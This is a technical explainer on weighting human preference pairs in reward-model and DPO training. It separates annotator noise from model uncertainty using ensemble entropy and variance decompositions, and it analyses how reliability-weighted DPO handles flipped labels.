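# Annotator noise and reward-model uncertainty in the weighting of preference pairs

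## Preference pairs, unreliable labels and per-pair weights

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label that says which response a person preferred. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these pairs to adjust a model after it has learned to predict text. Some labels are unreliable, so many training methods give each pair a weight, a number that scales the pair's effect on training.

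A preference pair may get a low weight because people's answers to the comparison are close to random or wrong, or because the model used to set the weight had too little relevant data to assess the comparison. Statisticians call randomness in the answers aleatoric uncertainty and uncertainty from too little data epistemic uncertainty. A weight that suits one kind may be harmful for the other.

### From a comparison to a loss

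In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that comparisons are collected because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator, the person who supplies the label, preferred GPT-4's answer.

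Some projects make annotators choose one response, while others offer a scale with "about the same" in the middle. When several annotators judge the same pair, developers usually keep only the majority's choice, so a three-to-nothing vote and a two-to-one vote look identical in the training data.

The next step is to fit a reward model, which gives each response a score. A developer takes a pretrained language model, removes its final output layer and puts in one that returns a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. The difference between the scores of two responses is the margin, m. To connect margins with labels, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about paired comparisons:

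P(a preferred to b) = σ(m), where m = r(x, a) − r(x, b) and σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The function σ is the logistic function. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73% and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so comparisons reveal only the differences between scores.

Training then adjusts the model's scores to make the recorded labels more probable. The loss on pair i is −log σ(m_i), where m_i is the recorded winner's score minus the loser's. The loss is about 0.05 when the recorded winner scores 3 higher than the loser, 0.69 when the two scores are equal, and 3.05 when the recorded winner scores 3 lower.

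Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. In the older procedure, the developer trains the language model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model (usually the same model before this stage). The best solution to that problem has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Turn the formula round and the reward becomes β times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses share that term, so it cancels in the margin:

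m = β [ log( π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ) − log( π(b|x) / π_ref(b|x) ) ]

Here π is the language model being trained and π_ref is the reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this margin in the same loss, −log σ(m), to train the language model directly. Most of what follows about margins applies to both reward models and DPO.

The loss already weights each pair. Rafailov and colleagues derived its gradient, which gives the direction and size of each pair's effect on the model, and found that it contains the factor σ(−m). That factor is 0.05 when the model already puts the recorded winner ahead by 3, and 0.95 when it puts the winner behind by 3. This is sensible when the labels are correct, because training concentrates on the pairs that the model still orders wrongly. But the better the model has learned what people really prefer, the harder a wrong label pushes it away from that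 preference.

That is one motive for adding a per-pair weight, w_i, from outside:

L = Σ w_i · [ −log σ(m_i) ]

In the plain weighted loss, setting every w_i to 1 gives the ordinary loss, a weight of 0 removes a pair, and a weight of one half halves its contribution. The same weight can have a different effect in methods that place it elsewhere in the loss. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) treats w_i as the probability that the label matches the true preference and puts it inside the logarithm, as −log[ w_i σ(m_i) + (1 − w_i) σ(−m_i) ]. At a weight of one half, the bracket equals one half whatever the margin, so the pair contributes no gradient. At 0, the loss treats the opposite label as correct.

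### Why labels are unreliable

Even expert annotators often disagree. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports written by AI. Three of them judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs, compared with 50% and 25% if they had chosen at random. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

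The researchers made these comparisons hard by keeping only the two best reports for each question. But the figure is not unusual. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical range of 60% to 75% for earlier work. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people who relabelled a human-verified dataset without AI tools matched the original labels 76% to 81% of the time.

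An agreement rate gives little information about why annotators disagree. If every pair in the research-report data had a clear winner and each expert got it wrong 17% of the time, two experts would agree on about 71% of pairs. The agreement rate would also be about 71% if experts never erred on 43% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 57%. The share of unanimous verdicts would be about 57% in both cases. Yet a sensible weighting scheme would treat all pairs alike in the first case and drop more than half of them in the second.

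Labels can be unreliable for at least three reasons. The simplest is random choice at a near-tie, where the true preference probability is close to one half. An annotator who sees no difference but has to answer will choose arbitrarily. The best way to detect this is to ask the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it only "slightly better". Near-ties would produce a gap in this direction, but with 46 and 29 comparisons in the two groups, it could be due to chance. Switching to "about the same" also counted as a change, so the participants appear somewhat less consistent than they would have if forced to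 choose.

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding and distinguishes such "non-attitudes" from weak preferences that people form on the spot. Someone who picks response A in 75% of contexts does have a preference, which the Bradley–Terry model can represent as a margin of about 1.1, but a label from someone with no view doesn't reflect any preference.

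A flip is a label that is the opposite of what the annotator would prefer on careful judgment. Carelessness produces flips, as do the unclear guidelines, lapses of attention and mistakes by participants or administrators listed in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025). Misleading style also produces them. One prompt in HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, asks for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, and one response confidently offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. An annotator who doesn't know number theory may well choose that response because it is fluent.

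Flips are hard to detect from a single label. Luo and colleagues proved that, if a label is equally likely to be flipped or honest, even a judge who knew the true margin m would misjudge whether it was flipped with probability at least 1 / (1 + e^|m|). With a margin of 3, that is about 5%. At an exact tie it is one half, but the distinction hardly matters there because the label is equally likely to favor either response whether or not it was flipped.

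The remaining source is stable disagreement between annotators who want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgments in two datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. After setting aside the pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found diverging preferences in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref. They then read samples of these pairs to find the causes. The most common was length, which played a part in 44% of the disagreements in HelpSteer2 and 38% in MultiPref. Asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, for example, one model wrote 356 words and another 53, and some people like the long answer. Factual errors and other defects in the responses played a part in only 24% of the disagreements in HelpSteer2 and 14% in MultiPref. The researchers judged the causes themselves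 and agreed with one another only moderately, but their results suggest that dissenting labels are not mostly mistakes.

Culture and history can divide people too. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of Malaysia's independence, which people can date to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two of the three responses won majority support. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting responses at random at that rate would produce the same pattern on about 80% of prompts. The participants' written reasons are stronger evidence.

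*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes low agreement caused by annotator errors from low agreement caused by ambiguous instructions or real subjectivity. It cites evidence that annotation managers tend to treat all low-agreement labels as errors. The choice of which labels to discount can change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

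### Random labels and ignorant models

All three causes lie on the human side. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in a label that remains even if one knows the true preference probability. A choice between two equally good answers is random in this sense, and so is a slip of the mouse. Stable disagreement belongs here as well so long as the model has no information about who is judging: if 60% of annotators like short answers, the label from an annotator picked at random is a 60–40 draw. (With data on individual annotators, part of that randomness becomes predictable.)

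Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true preference probability, and more relevant data would reduce it. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, explains that the Bradley–Terry model separates it clearly from aleatoric uncertainty. Under that model, each response has one fixed score, and the label is a random draw with probability σ(m), where m is the difference between the two responses' scores. Aleatoric uncertainty comes entirely from the draw, while epistemic uncertainty is about the scores.

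Three invented cases illustrate the difference. The tied pair uses a prompt from MultiPref that asks for a refried-bean recipe in the style of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". Suppose both responses are good verse and people split evenly between them.

In the unfamiliar pair, a patient with a mechanical heart valve asks whether it is safe to switch from warfarin to apixaban, a newer blood thinner. One response says yes and the other says no. Cardiologists agree the answer is no, and the label records that. But the reward model's training data consist of poems, emails and computer code, and include nothing like this question.

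The mislabelled pair is the one about the South African president, with a single change: a hurried annotator has clicked on "Jacob Zuma".

| Pair | Careful judges who would prefer the recorded winner | Probability the model gives to the recorded label |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | 50% | 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar | 97% | 0.5 |
| Mislabelled | 3% | 0.05 |

The mislabelled pair stands out because the model's prediction conflicts with the label. The other two pairs look the same because the model predicts 0.5 for both. That is the right answer for the tied pair, but for the unfamiliar pair it reflects a lack of knowledge. Many scoring rules fit the training data equally well, and 0.5 is the mean of their predictions, some of which give the cautious answer a probability of 0.95 and others 0.05.

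Real models do not match the table exactly. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on majority labels from MultiPref. It gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.79 on pairs where annotators agreed, and 0.66 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. A well-fitted model's probabilities on the ties would be closer to 0.5, and so closer to its output for questions it has no basis to judge.

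Another hundred verdicts on the poems would leave that prediction at 0.5, whereas a hundred labelled comparisons on heart valves and blood thinners would move the other prediction towards 0.97. For now, both predictions are 0.5, so both pairs have a margin of 0, a loss of 0.69 and a gradient factor of one half. Any weight computed from the predicted probability alone must therefore be the same for both, even if one of them should count for less.

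## Splitting the uncertainty of one comparison into two parts

Someone who knows a coin is fair gives heads a probability of one half, and so does someone who knows nothing about the coin. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use this example to show how averaging over hypotheses hides ignorance. The tied and unfamiliar pairs differ in the same way, so telling them apart requires the individual predictions as well as the average.

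Developers usually get those predictions from an ensemble, a small group of reward models trained on the same task from different random starting points. The members represent all the models that fit the training data about equally well. They should agree on a comparison when the data determine the answer, and they may disagree otherwise. The formulas are based on this idea, though real ensembles only approximate it.

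### Two ways to divide the total

Let y be 1 if the annotator prefers response a and 0 if the annotator prefers response b. Each model gives its own probability p that y = 1, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities. A label that equals 1 with probability p̄ has variance p̄(1 − p̄), which peaks at 0.25 when p̄ is one half. Adding and subtracting the average of p² splits this total in two:

p̄(1 − p̄) = [ mean(p²) − p̄² ] + [ mean(p) − mean(p²) ] = Var(p) + mean( p(1 − p) )

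The first term, the variance of p across the models, is epistemic. It is zero whenever the models agree, even if they all give p = 0.5. The second term, the average of p(1 − p) over the models, is aleatoric. Each p(1 − p) is the variance the label would have if that model were exactly right.

The other common measure of uncertainty is entropy:

h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 for a certain outcome and 0.693 for an even chance, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The total is now the entropy of the average prediction:

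h(p̄) = [ h(p̄) − mean( h(p) ) ] + mean( h(p) )

The last term, the average entropy of the models' separate predictions, is the aleatoric uncertainty. The bracket is the epistemic uncertainty. It cannot be negative because h is concave, so the entropy of the average prediction is at least as large as the average entropy. The bracket is also the mutual information between the label and the model, which equals the expected information gain from collecting the label.

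Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) derived both splits for neural networks in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*. In one test they fitted 750 points from a noisy wave, with few points in two stretches. The epistemic term rose where points were scarce. The total, which also rises with the noise, did not identify those stretches. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the entropy split as standard for choosing which data to label and for detecting inputs unlike the training data. Melo and colleagues apply it to preference pairs, using the Bradley–Terry model to calculate each p.

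The choice between variance and entropy depends on the loss. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) explains that variance is the expected loss of the best available prediction under squared error, and entropy is the equivalent under log loss. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) similarly interprets each epistemic term as the expected fall in the loss from learning the true probability. Reward models and DPO train on a log loss, −log σ(m), so the entropy version is in the same units as the training loss.

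### The three pairs in a four-member ensemble

Suppose four reward models score the tied, unfamiliar and mislabelled pairs without having been trained on them. The predictions below are the probabilities of preferring the first poem, the answer that it is not safe to switch to apixaban, and GPT-4's answer about the South African president.

| Pair | Four predictions | Entropy: total = aleatoric + epistemic | Variance: total = aleatoric + epistemic |
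|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 = 0.693 + 0 | 0.250 = 0.250 + 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.05, 0.95, 0.10, 0.90 | 0.693 = 0.262 + 0.431 | 0.250 = 0.069 + 0.181 |
| Mislabelled | 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.2664 = 0.2618 + 0.0046 | 0.0694 = 0.0688 + 0.0006 |

The first two pairs have the same average prediction and the same total, but the parts are very different. On the poems, all four models give an even chance, so all of the total is aleatoric. On the heart-valve question, each model is fairly confident. A prediction of 0.05 or 0.95 has an entropy of 0.199 nats, and a prediction of 0.10 or 0.90 has 0.325, so the average is 0.262. The other 0.431 nats come entirely from disagreement among the models.

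The mislabelled pair has the same aleatoric term as the unfamiliar one, because h is the same at 0.05 as at 0.95. Its epistemic term is close to zero, since all four models favor GPT-4's answer. Neither formula uses the hurried annotator's click on "Jacob Zuma", so every number in that row would be the same if the annotator had clicked on the other answer. The loss does depend on the click. For the average prediction of 0.925, it is 2.59 with the wrong label and 0.08 with the right one. The aleatoric term can include the general chance that an annotator slips, but it can't show whether this annotator did, so finding flipped labels requires comparing the prediction with the recorded label.

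The two epistemic terms are closely related. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) expands the entropy around the average prediction, and for a yes/no label the result is

mutual information ≈ Var(p) / ( 2 p̄(1 − p̄) )

This gives 0.0045 for the mislabelled pair, almost the exact value, but only 0.36 for the unfamiliar pair, where the models' predictions are far apart. Under the formula, the same variance gives a larger value in the entropy version when the average prediction is close to 0 or 1, so the two measures can rank pairs differently.

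Some common ways to compute disagreement give numbers that don't fit into either sum. *RewardUQ* computes the standard deviation across an ensemble of K models with K − 1 in the denominator, a usual correction for small samples. Applied to the four models' probabilities for the unfamiliar pair, this correction would raise the variance from 0.181 to 0.242, and the two parts would add up to 0.31 instead of 0.25. *RewardUQ* also measures the spread of the scores, not of the probabilities. Two models with margins of 3 and 6 are as far apart in score as two with margins of −1.5 and 1.5. But the first two give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.998, while the other two give 0.18 and 0.82 and so disagree about which response people prefer.

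### Randomness in the label or in the reward

Whether a spread of scores is epistemic depends on what one assumes about the scores. The plain Bradley–Terry model treats the annotator's choice as random and, as an appendix to *RewardUQ* points out, the rewards as fixed. Under that assumption, if two reward models give the same response different scores, at least one is wrong, and the disagreement is entirely epistemic.

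Some researchers assume instead that the reward is random. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* by Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), each reward is a draw from a normal distribution, and the model predicts the mean and spread of that distribution. If the two responses in a pair have reward variances s² and s′², the margin becomes m plus a normal error with variance s² + s′². The probability of a label is then the logistic function of this margin, averaged over the error.

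This averaging flattens the curve. With no noise in the rewards, a margin of 3 gives a probability of 95%. With a standard deviation of 2 in each reward, it gives 82%, and with a standard deviation of 10, only 58%. As the noise grows, the curve approaches a flat line at one half. So a model of this type can fit an evenly split pair with either rewards that are equal on average or rewards that are very noisy.

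"Reward variance" can therefore refer to either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Lou and colleagues treat the variance predicted by a single model as aleatoric and the disagreement among three such models as epistemic. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, only the disagreement is meaningful.

One yes/no label per pair can't show which assumption is right. A probability of 82% fits a margin of 3 with noisy rewards as well as it fits a margin of 1.5 with fixed rewards. The Bradley–Terry formula is also consistent with both assumptions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it as a special case of a model in which rewards are random and the annotator picks whichever is higher. In a textbook example, the rewards have independent errors from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. The difference between two such errors has a logistic distribution, so the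 probability of preferring a is exactly σ(m). Placing the randomness in the label is therefore a convention, but a convenient one, because any spread in the scores then has a single meaning.

### What unlimited data would remove

Whether a proposed weight is epistemic or aleatoric depends on what would happen to it with unlimited further data of the same kind, meaning similar prompts and responses labeled by the same pool of annotators under the same instructions. It is epistemic if it would shrink to zero, but if it would settle above zero, the value that remains is aleatoric.

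The variance across models counts as epistemic, since with enough data every model should reach the same prediction. The average of p(1 − p) would then settle at its true value, which is 0.25 for the tied pair of poems. The total includes both kinds of uncertainty, so with more data it would stay at 0.693 nats for the poems but fall to about 0.135 nats, the entropy of a prediction of 0.97, for the heart-valve question.

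Lail (2026) ran a small version of this test in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*. A language model read descriptions of 500 three-sided dice and predicted how often each side would come up. A statistical model then combined each prediction with up to ten actual rolls, which stood in for human labels. As the rolls accumulated, the average epistemic term fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the aleatoric term stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, slightly below its true value of 0.892. Dice are an easy case because every roll of a die comes from the same fixed distribution, whereas human labels can shift as annotators get tired and projects change their guidelines.

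The test can also show that a measure is misnamed. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, trained an ensemble to judge individual steps in mathematical solutions. They call a step aleatorically uncertain if the ensemble's average prediction is not confident enough, with a threshold of 0.95 in their main setting, and epistemically uncertain if the standard deviation across the ensemble exceeds 0.005. The unfamiliar pair has both kinds of uncertainty by these rules. But training on enough comparisons about heart valves would move the average to 0.97 and remove the "aleatoric" flag, so that flag measures total uncertainty. The misnaming does little harm in their method, which requests a label for any solution with either flag. A scheme that used the same definition to discard aleatoric pairs would lose the heart-valve question along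 with the poems.

More data would not remove the high loss on a flipped label either. If 97% of careful judges prefer GPT-4's answer, a perfect model would still have a loss of 3.5 on the label that favors "Jacob Zuma". More data about South African politics would make the conflict with that label clearer.

### What counts as irreducible

The result of this test depends on what counts as "data of the same kind". The main conceptual objection to the split is that the boundary between the two parts depends on choices that have little to do with the pair itself. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers use two words for too many quantities, among them the spread of the training labels, the spread of the labels used for evaluation and the uncertainty a model would have after infinite data. They say that a proper definition of the irreducible part has to specify the loss, the learning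 method and the policy for collecting data. The collection policy matters for the unfamiliar pair because, if a developer goes on collecting comparisons of poems and code, the models may never agree about blood thinners, however much data arrives.

The split also depends on the model's inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show how two overlapping classes can become separable once the learner has a second feature. This removes the aleatoric uncertainty but raises the epistemic uncertainty, because the learner needs more data to use the extra feature. Suppose that half of the annotators choose the first poem 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. If the model's input doesn't identify the annotator, the label has a variance of 0.25, all of it aleatoric. Applying the variance formula again, across people, gives 0.09 from each person's inconsistency and 0.16 from the differences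 between people. If the developer adds the annotator's identity to the input, the 0.16 becomes epistemic for a new annotator and falls close to zero for one whose tastes the model has learned. Lail makes a similar three-way split for numerical ratings, and points out that one rating per person for each item is not enough to separate inconsistency from disagreement.

A model can also be too simple for the data. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these circular preferences, so with unlimited data a Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts 0.5 for every pair. Every model in an ensemble makes the same predictions, so the formula counts the full 0.693 nats as aleatoric, although the labels have an entropy of only 0.611. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe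 two schools of thought about uncertainty that arises because a model is too simple. One counts it as aleatoric because no amount of data will remove it, and the other doesn't, because a better type of model would. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, found more circularity than chance would produce in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two language models.

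Xing also raises a difficulty that is more serious for preference data. A pair can split annotators evenly because the responses are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that people overlook. In Xing's model, limited attention multiplies the true difference by a factor β. With a true difference of 3 and a β of 0.1, 57% of annotators choose the better response. With full attention, a true difference of 0.3 would give the same 57%. More votes of the same kind would make the 57% estimate more precise but would not distinguish the two cases. Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot in general separate value from attention.

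If laypeople had judged the heart-valve question instead of cardiologists, they might well have split evenly, and an ensemble trained on enough of their votes would have treated it like the poems. That uncertainty is aleatoric by the unlimited-data test, but one cardiologist could remove most of it. Each layperson's label carries little information, so a low weight may be reasonable for those labels, but the pair is still worth sending to an expert.

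Even with these choices fixed, the formulas give only estimates. The ensemble's estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty for the unfamiliar pair was 0.262 nats, but if 97% of judges agree, the true figure is 0.135. More data would then remove 0.56 nats, not the 0.43 given by the epistemic term. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that such errors can be large even in very simple models that handle probabilities exactly, because a model with little data predicts further data poorly. They recommend paying less attention to the infinite-data split and estimating how much uncertainty a realistic amount of new data would remove.

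Researchers also disagree about what the epistemic term should measure. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question both entropy terms and the practice of adding them. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) summarizes one of their objections, that mutual information does not peak under complete ignorance. A learner that gives equal weight to every probability from 0 to 1 has an epistemic term of only 0.19 nats. The four models that split over blood thinners have 0.43, and a learner that has narrowed the options to exactly 0 or 1 has the maximum, 0.69. Kirchhof and colleagues explain that this last learner's ignorance would be nearly minimal if measured by the number of models still plausible. Measuring ignorance by distance from the training data would require knowing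 what the model was trained on.

The practical reason to weight pairs by mutual information is that it tracks how much the next label is likely to reduce the model's uncertainty, which can differ from how much uncertainty the model has. One label can settle the question for the learner with only two options left, while the learner for which every option is still possible gains much less information from its first label.

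## Weights computed from one model's margin or its disagreement with the label

Training an ensemble takes several times as much compute as training one reward model, so many weighting schemes rely on a single model. The weight of a pair can depend on the size of that model's margin, whatever the label, or on whether the margin agrees with the label. Either way, the weight doesn't separate randomness in the labels from uncertainty in the model itself.

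### The size of the margin

A developer can give a pair more weight when the model scores its two responses very differently. A simple weight of this kind is |2p − 1|, where p is the model's probability for the recorded label. It is 0 when p is one half and approaches 1 as p approaches 0 or 1.

A model that predicts 0.5 for the tied pair of poems and the unfamiliar heart-valve pair gives both a weight of 0. With unlimited data, the poems' weight would stay at 0, but the prediction for the heart-valve pair would reach 0.97, raising its weight to 0.94. A low weight of this type therefore reflects total uncertainty, which includes annotator noise and the model's own uncertainty.

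But a single model may not predict 0.5 for an unfamiliar pair. In the four-member ensemble, 0.5 was the average of four confident predictions. Any one of those models would give the pair a weight of 0.8 or 0.9, including the two that score the dangerous answer higher. So the same scheme can also give an unfamiliar pair a high weight because the model is more confident than its training data justify.

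Researchers sometimes read a small margin as a sign that the comparison is unclear. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had the language model Qwen3-14B choose between two responses and measured the gap between the log probabilities of its two possible verdicts. Accuracy rose steeply with the gap, and the paper describes pairs with small gaps as ambiguous. It uses the gap to decide when a model should reconsider its verdict, not to weight training pairs.

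On RM-Bench, a test for reward models, their trained model was right 74.8% of the time when it answered at once and 84.2% when it always reconsidered. Reconsidering only the pairs with small gaps raised accuracy to 81.9%, three-quarters of the full improvement. Many of those pairs must have had a clear winner that the model first missed, because further thought cannot raise accuracy on a true tie. But benchmark pairs come with a correct answer, so they may include fewer ties than ordinary preference data.

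*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the margin to mix three losses. One reinforces the label, one reverses it and one pushes the margin towards zero. The method applies the zero-margin loss both when the responses are about equally good and when the margin provides too little evidence. On MultiPref, this loss's average share of the mix was 10% for pairs that most annotators called a tie, only slightly higher than the 8% for pairs on which all annotators agreed.

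### Disagreement with the label

Because the size of the margin is the same whichever response the annotator chose, other schemes compare the margin with the label.

There is a good statistical reason to give less weight to labels that disagree with the model. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) derives the weights that would undo the effect of flipped labels. Suppose 97% of careful judges prefer one answer, and 20% of labels flip at random. Then 78.2% of the recorded labels favor that answer, and ordinary training would settle on that figure. To recover 97%, each label for the better answer has to count about nine times as much as each label for the worse one. If careful judges are evenly split, the two labels should count equally.

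This formula requires the true preference probability, but that is what the developer is training the model to estimate. Qu and colleagues instead use the model's current margin, rescaled by a small network. This works when the model is right, but if the model gives the correct heart-valve answer a probability of 0.05, the formula makes the wrong label count nearly six times as much as the right one.

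The small network learns without clean labels. Its training favors weights that keep the model's predictions stable when the prompt is translated into Chinese and back. This encourages consistency, but the model can still favor the wrong answer under both wordings.

The loss has the same weakness, because a flipped label and a correct label that the model wrongly contradicts can have the same loss (3.0 when p is 0.05). *ROPO* (2024) alternates between training that suppresses the gradients of highly uncertain pairs and filtering that removes pairs according to their loss.

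### How reliability-weighted DPO sets a weight

In reliability-weighted DPO, the weight w is the probability that the label matches the true preference, and Luo and colleagues estimate it for every pair while training the model. Let A = 2p − 1 be the model's agreement with the label, which runs from −1 (the model is certain that the label is wrong) to 1. The probability of the recorded label is then

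w p + (1 − w)(1 − p) = 1/2 + (w − 1/2) A

Ordinary DPO is the case w = 1. Without a further restriction, the best fit would set w to 0, and so reverse the label, whenever the model contradicts it even slightly. Luo and colleagues therefore add a penalty on u = −log w, which is 0 at full weight and grows as the weight falls:

penalty = λu − u² / (2a) while u ≤ aλ, and aλ² / 2 beyond that

The penalty starts with slope λ, so a mild contradiction is not enough to lower the weight. The slope then declines to zero at a rate set by a, so the penalty stays finite even for a full reversal.

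The algorithm alternates between updating the weights and training the model. For each weight update, it replaces the penalty with a straight line whose slope is s = max(0, λ + (log w)/a), where w is the current weight. At the start, all weights are 1 and s equals λ. The new weight has a closed form:

- if A ≥ 0, the weight is 1
- if A < 0 and s > 0, the weight is s(1 − A) / [ 2|A|(1 + s) ], or 1 if that is smaller
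- if A < 0 and s = 0, the weight is 0

A label can keep its full weight, lose some of it, or be reversed. It keeps its full weight as long as A is at least −s/(2 + s). If A is lower, the weight falls, which reduces s, so the next update may lower the weight further. Some weights settle at an intermediate value. Others drop to e^(−aλ) or lower, which makes s 0, and the next update then reverses the label if the model still disagrees with it.

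With λ = 1, and without the method's step of dividing the margins by a measure of their typical spread, a label loses weight on the first pass if the model gives it a probability p below one third. For p = 0.05, A is −0.9 and the weight is 1.9 / (2 × 0.9 × 2), or about 0.53.

| Pair and label | p now | Weight after one pass | Weight if the model had unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied, either label | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
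| Unfamiliar, correct label, model right | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar, correct label, model wrong | 0.05 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Mislabelled | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The hurried annotator's click on "Jacob Zuma" and the cardiologists' correct advice get the same reduced weight. In the heart-valve case, the method attributes the model's error to the annotator. More data would restore that pair's weight, so the reduction came from epistemic uncertainty, whereas the click would remain suspect however much the model learned. A wrong label on the heart-valve question would keep its full weight as long as the model made the same mistake.

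A weight of 0.53 almost removes the pair, because a label has no effect at a weight of one half. A label with p = 0.05 changes the margin with a gradient factor of 0.95 at full weight and 0.006 at 0.53. If a is set so that reversal begins at a weight of 0.3, and the model's prediction stays at 0.05, further passes lower the weight from 0.53 to 0.34, 0.09 and then 0, and the method trains on the opposite of the cardiologists' advice.

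Even with unlimited data, this weight would not measure only flipped labels. If 20% of people honestly prefer the less popular response, a perfect model gives their labels a probability of 0.2. The first pass then sets the weight to 0.67, which leaves about a sixth of the usual gradient. The method would treat these people's stable preferences as partly mistaken.

### Results with planted flips

Luo and colleagues tested the method first in simulations, where they knew every true margin and a linear model could represent the preferences exactly. When they flipped labels only on pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5, the method lowered the weights of 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the others. These conditions were favorable, with 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons to estimate only 10 or 50 coefficients.

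They then fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose labels come from AI ratings. They flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. They used a separate reward model to compare the resulting models' answers on 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained on the original labels with ordinary DPO.

| Share of labels flipped | Win rate, ordinary DPO | Win rate, reliability-weighted DPO | Flipped labels that lost weight | Other labels that lost weight |
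|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% | 31% | 11% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% | 31% | 11% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 30% | 13% |

By this measure, the weights prevented the harm from the flips. Yet they missed about 70% of the flipped labels. Of the labels whose weight they reduced, 76% were not planted flips at the lowest flip rate, 60% at the middle rate and half at the highest. With the settings that Luo and colleagues chose, no weight could fall below about 0.54, so the method never reversed a label.

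The planted flips cannot explain all of the benefit, because the weighted model also won 52.8% of comparisons when there were none. UltraFeedback's own errors may explain this. The weighted model was less accurate than ordinary DPO at predicting unflipped labels on held-out pairs, scoring 61.2% against 65.3% at the highest flip rate. Discounting correct labels on pairs that the model had not yet learned could have caused this drop, but the experiment does not identify the cause.

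The weights improved with training. After one pass through the data, 17% to 42% of the down-weighted labels were planted flips, depending on the flip rate. After two passes, the range was 24% to 50%. Some of the early reductions may have come from too little training, but the one-pass runs also used a looser threshold, which may explain part of the improvement.

### What a single label can reveal

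Even a model that knew the true margin of every pair could not find every flipped label. Luo and colleagues give a lower limit of 1 / (1 + e^|d|) on the error rate of a judge who knows the true margin d and sees one label. This limit is 0.38 at a margin of 0.5, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people honestly choose the less popular response with these same probabilities, so a surprising label may be honest.

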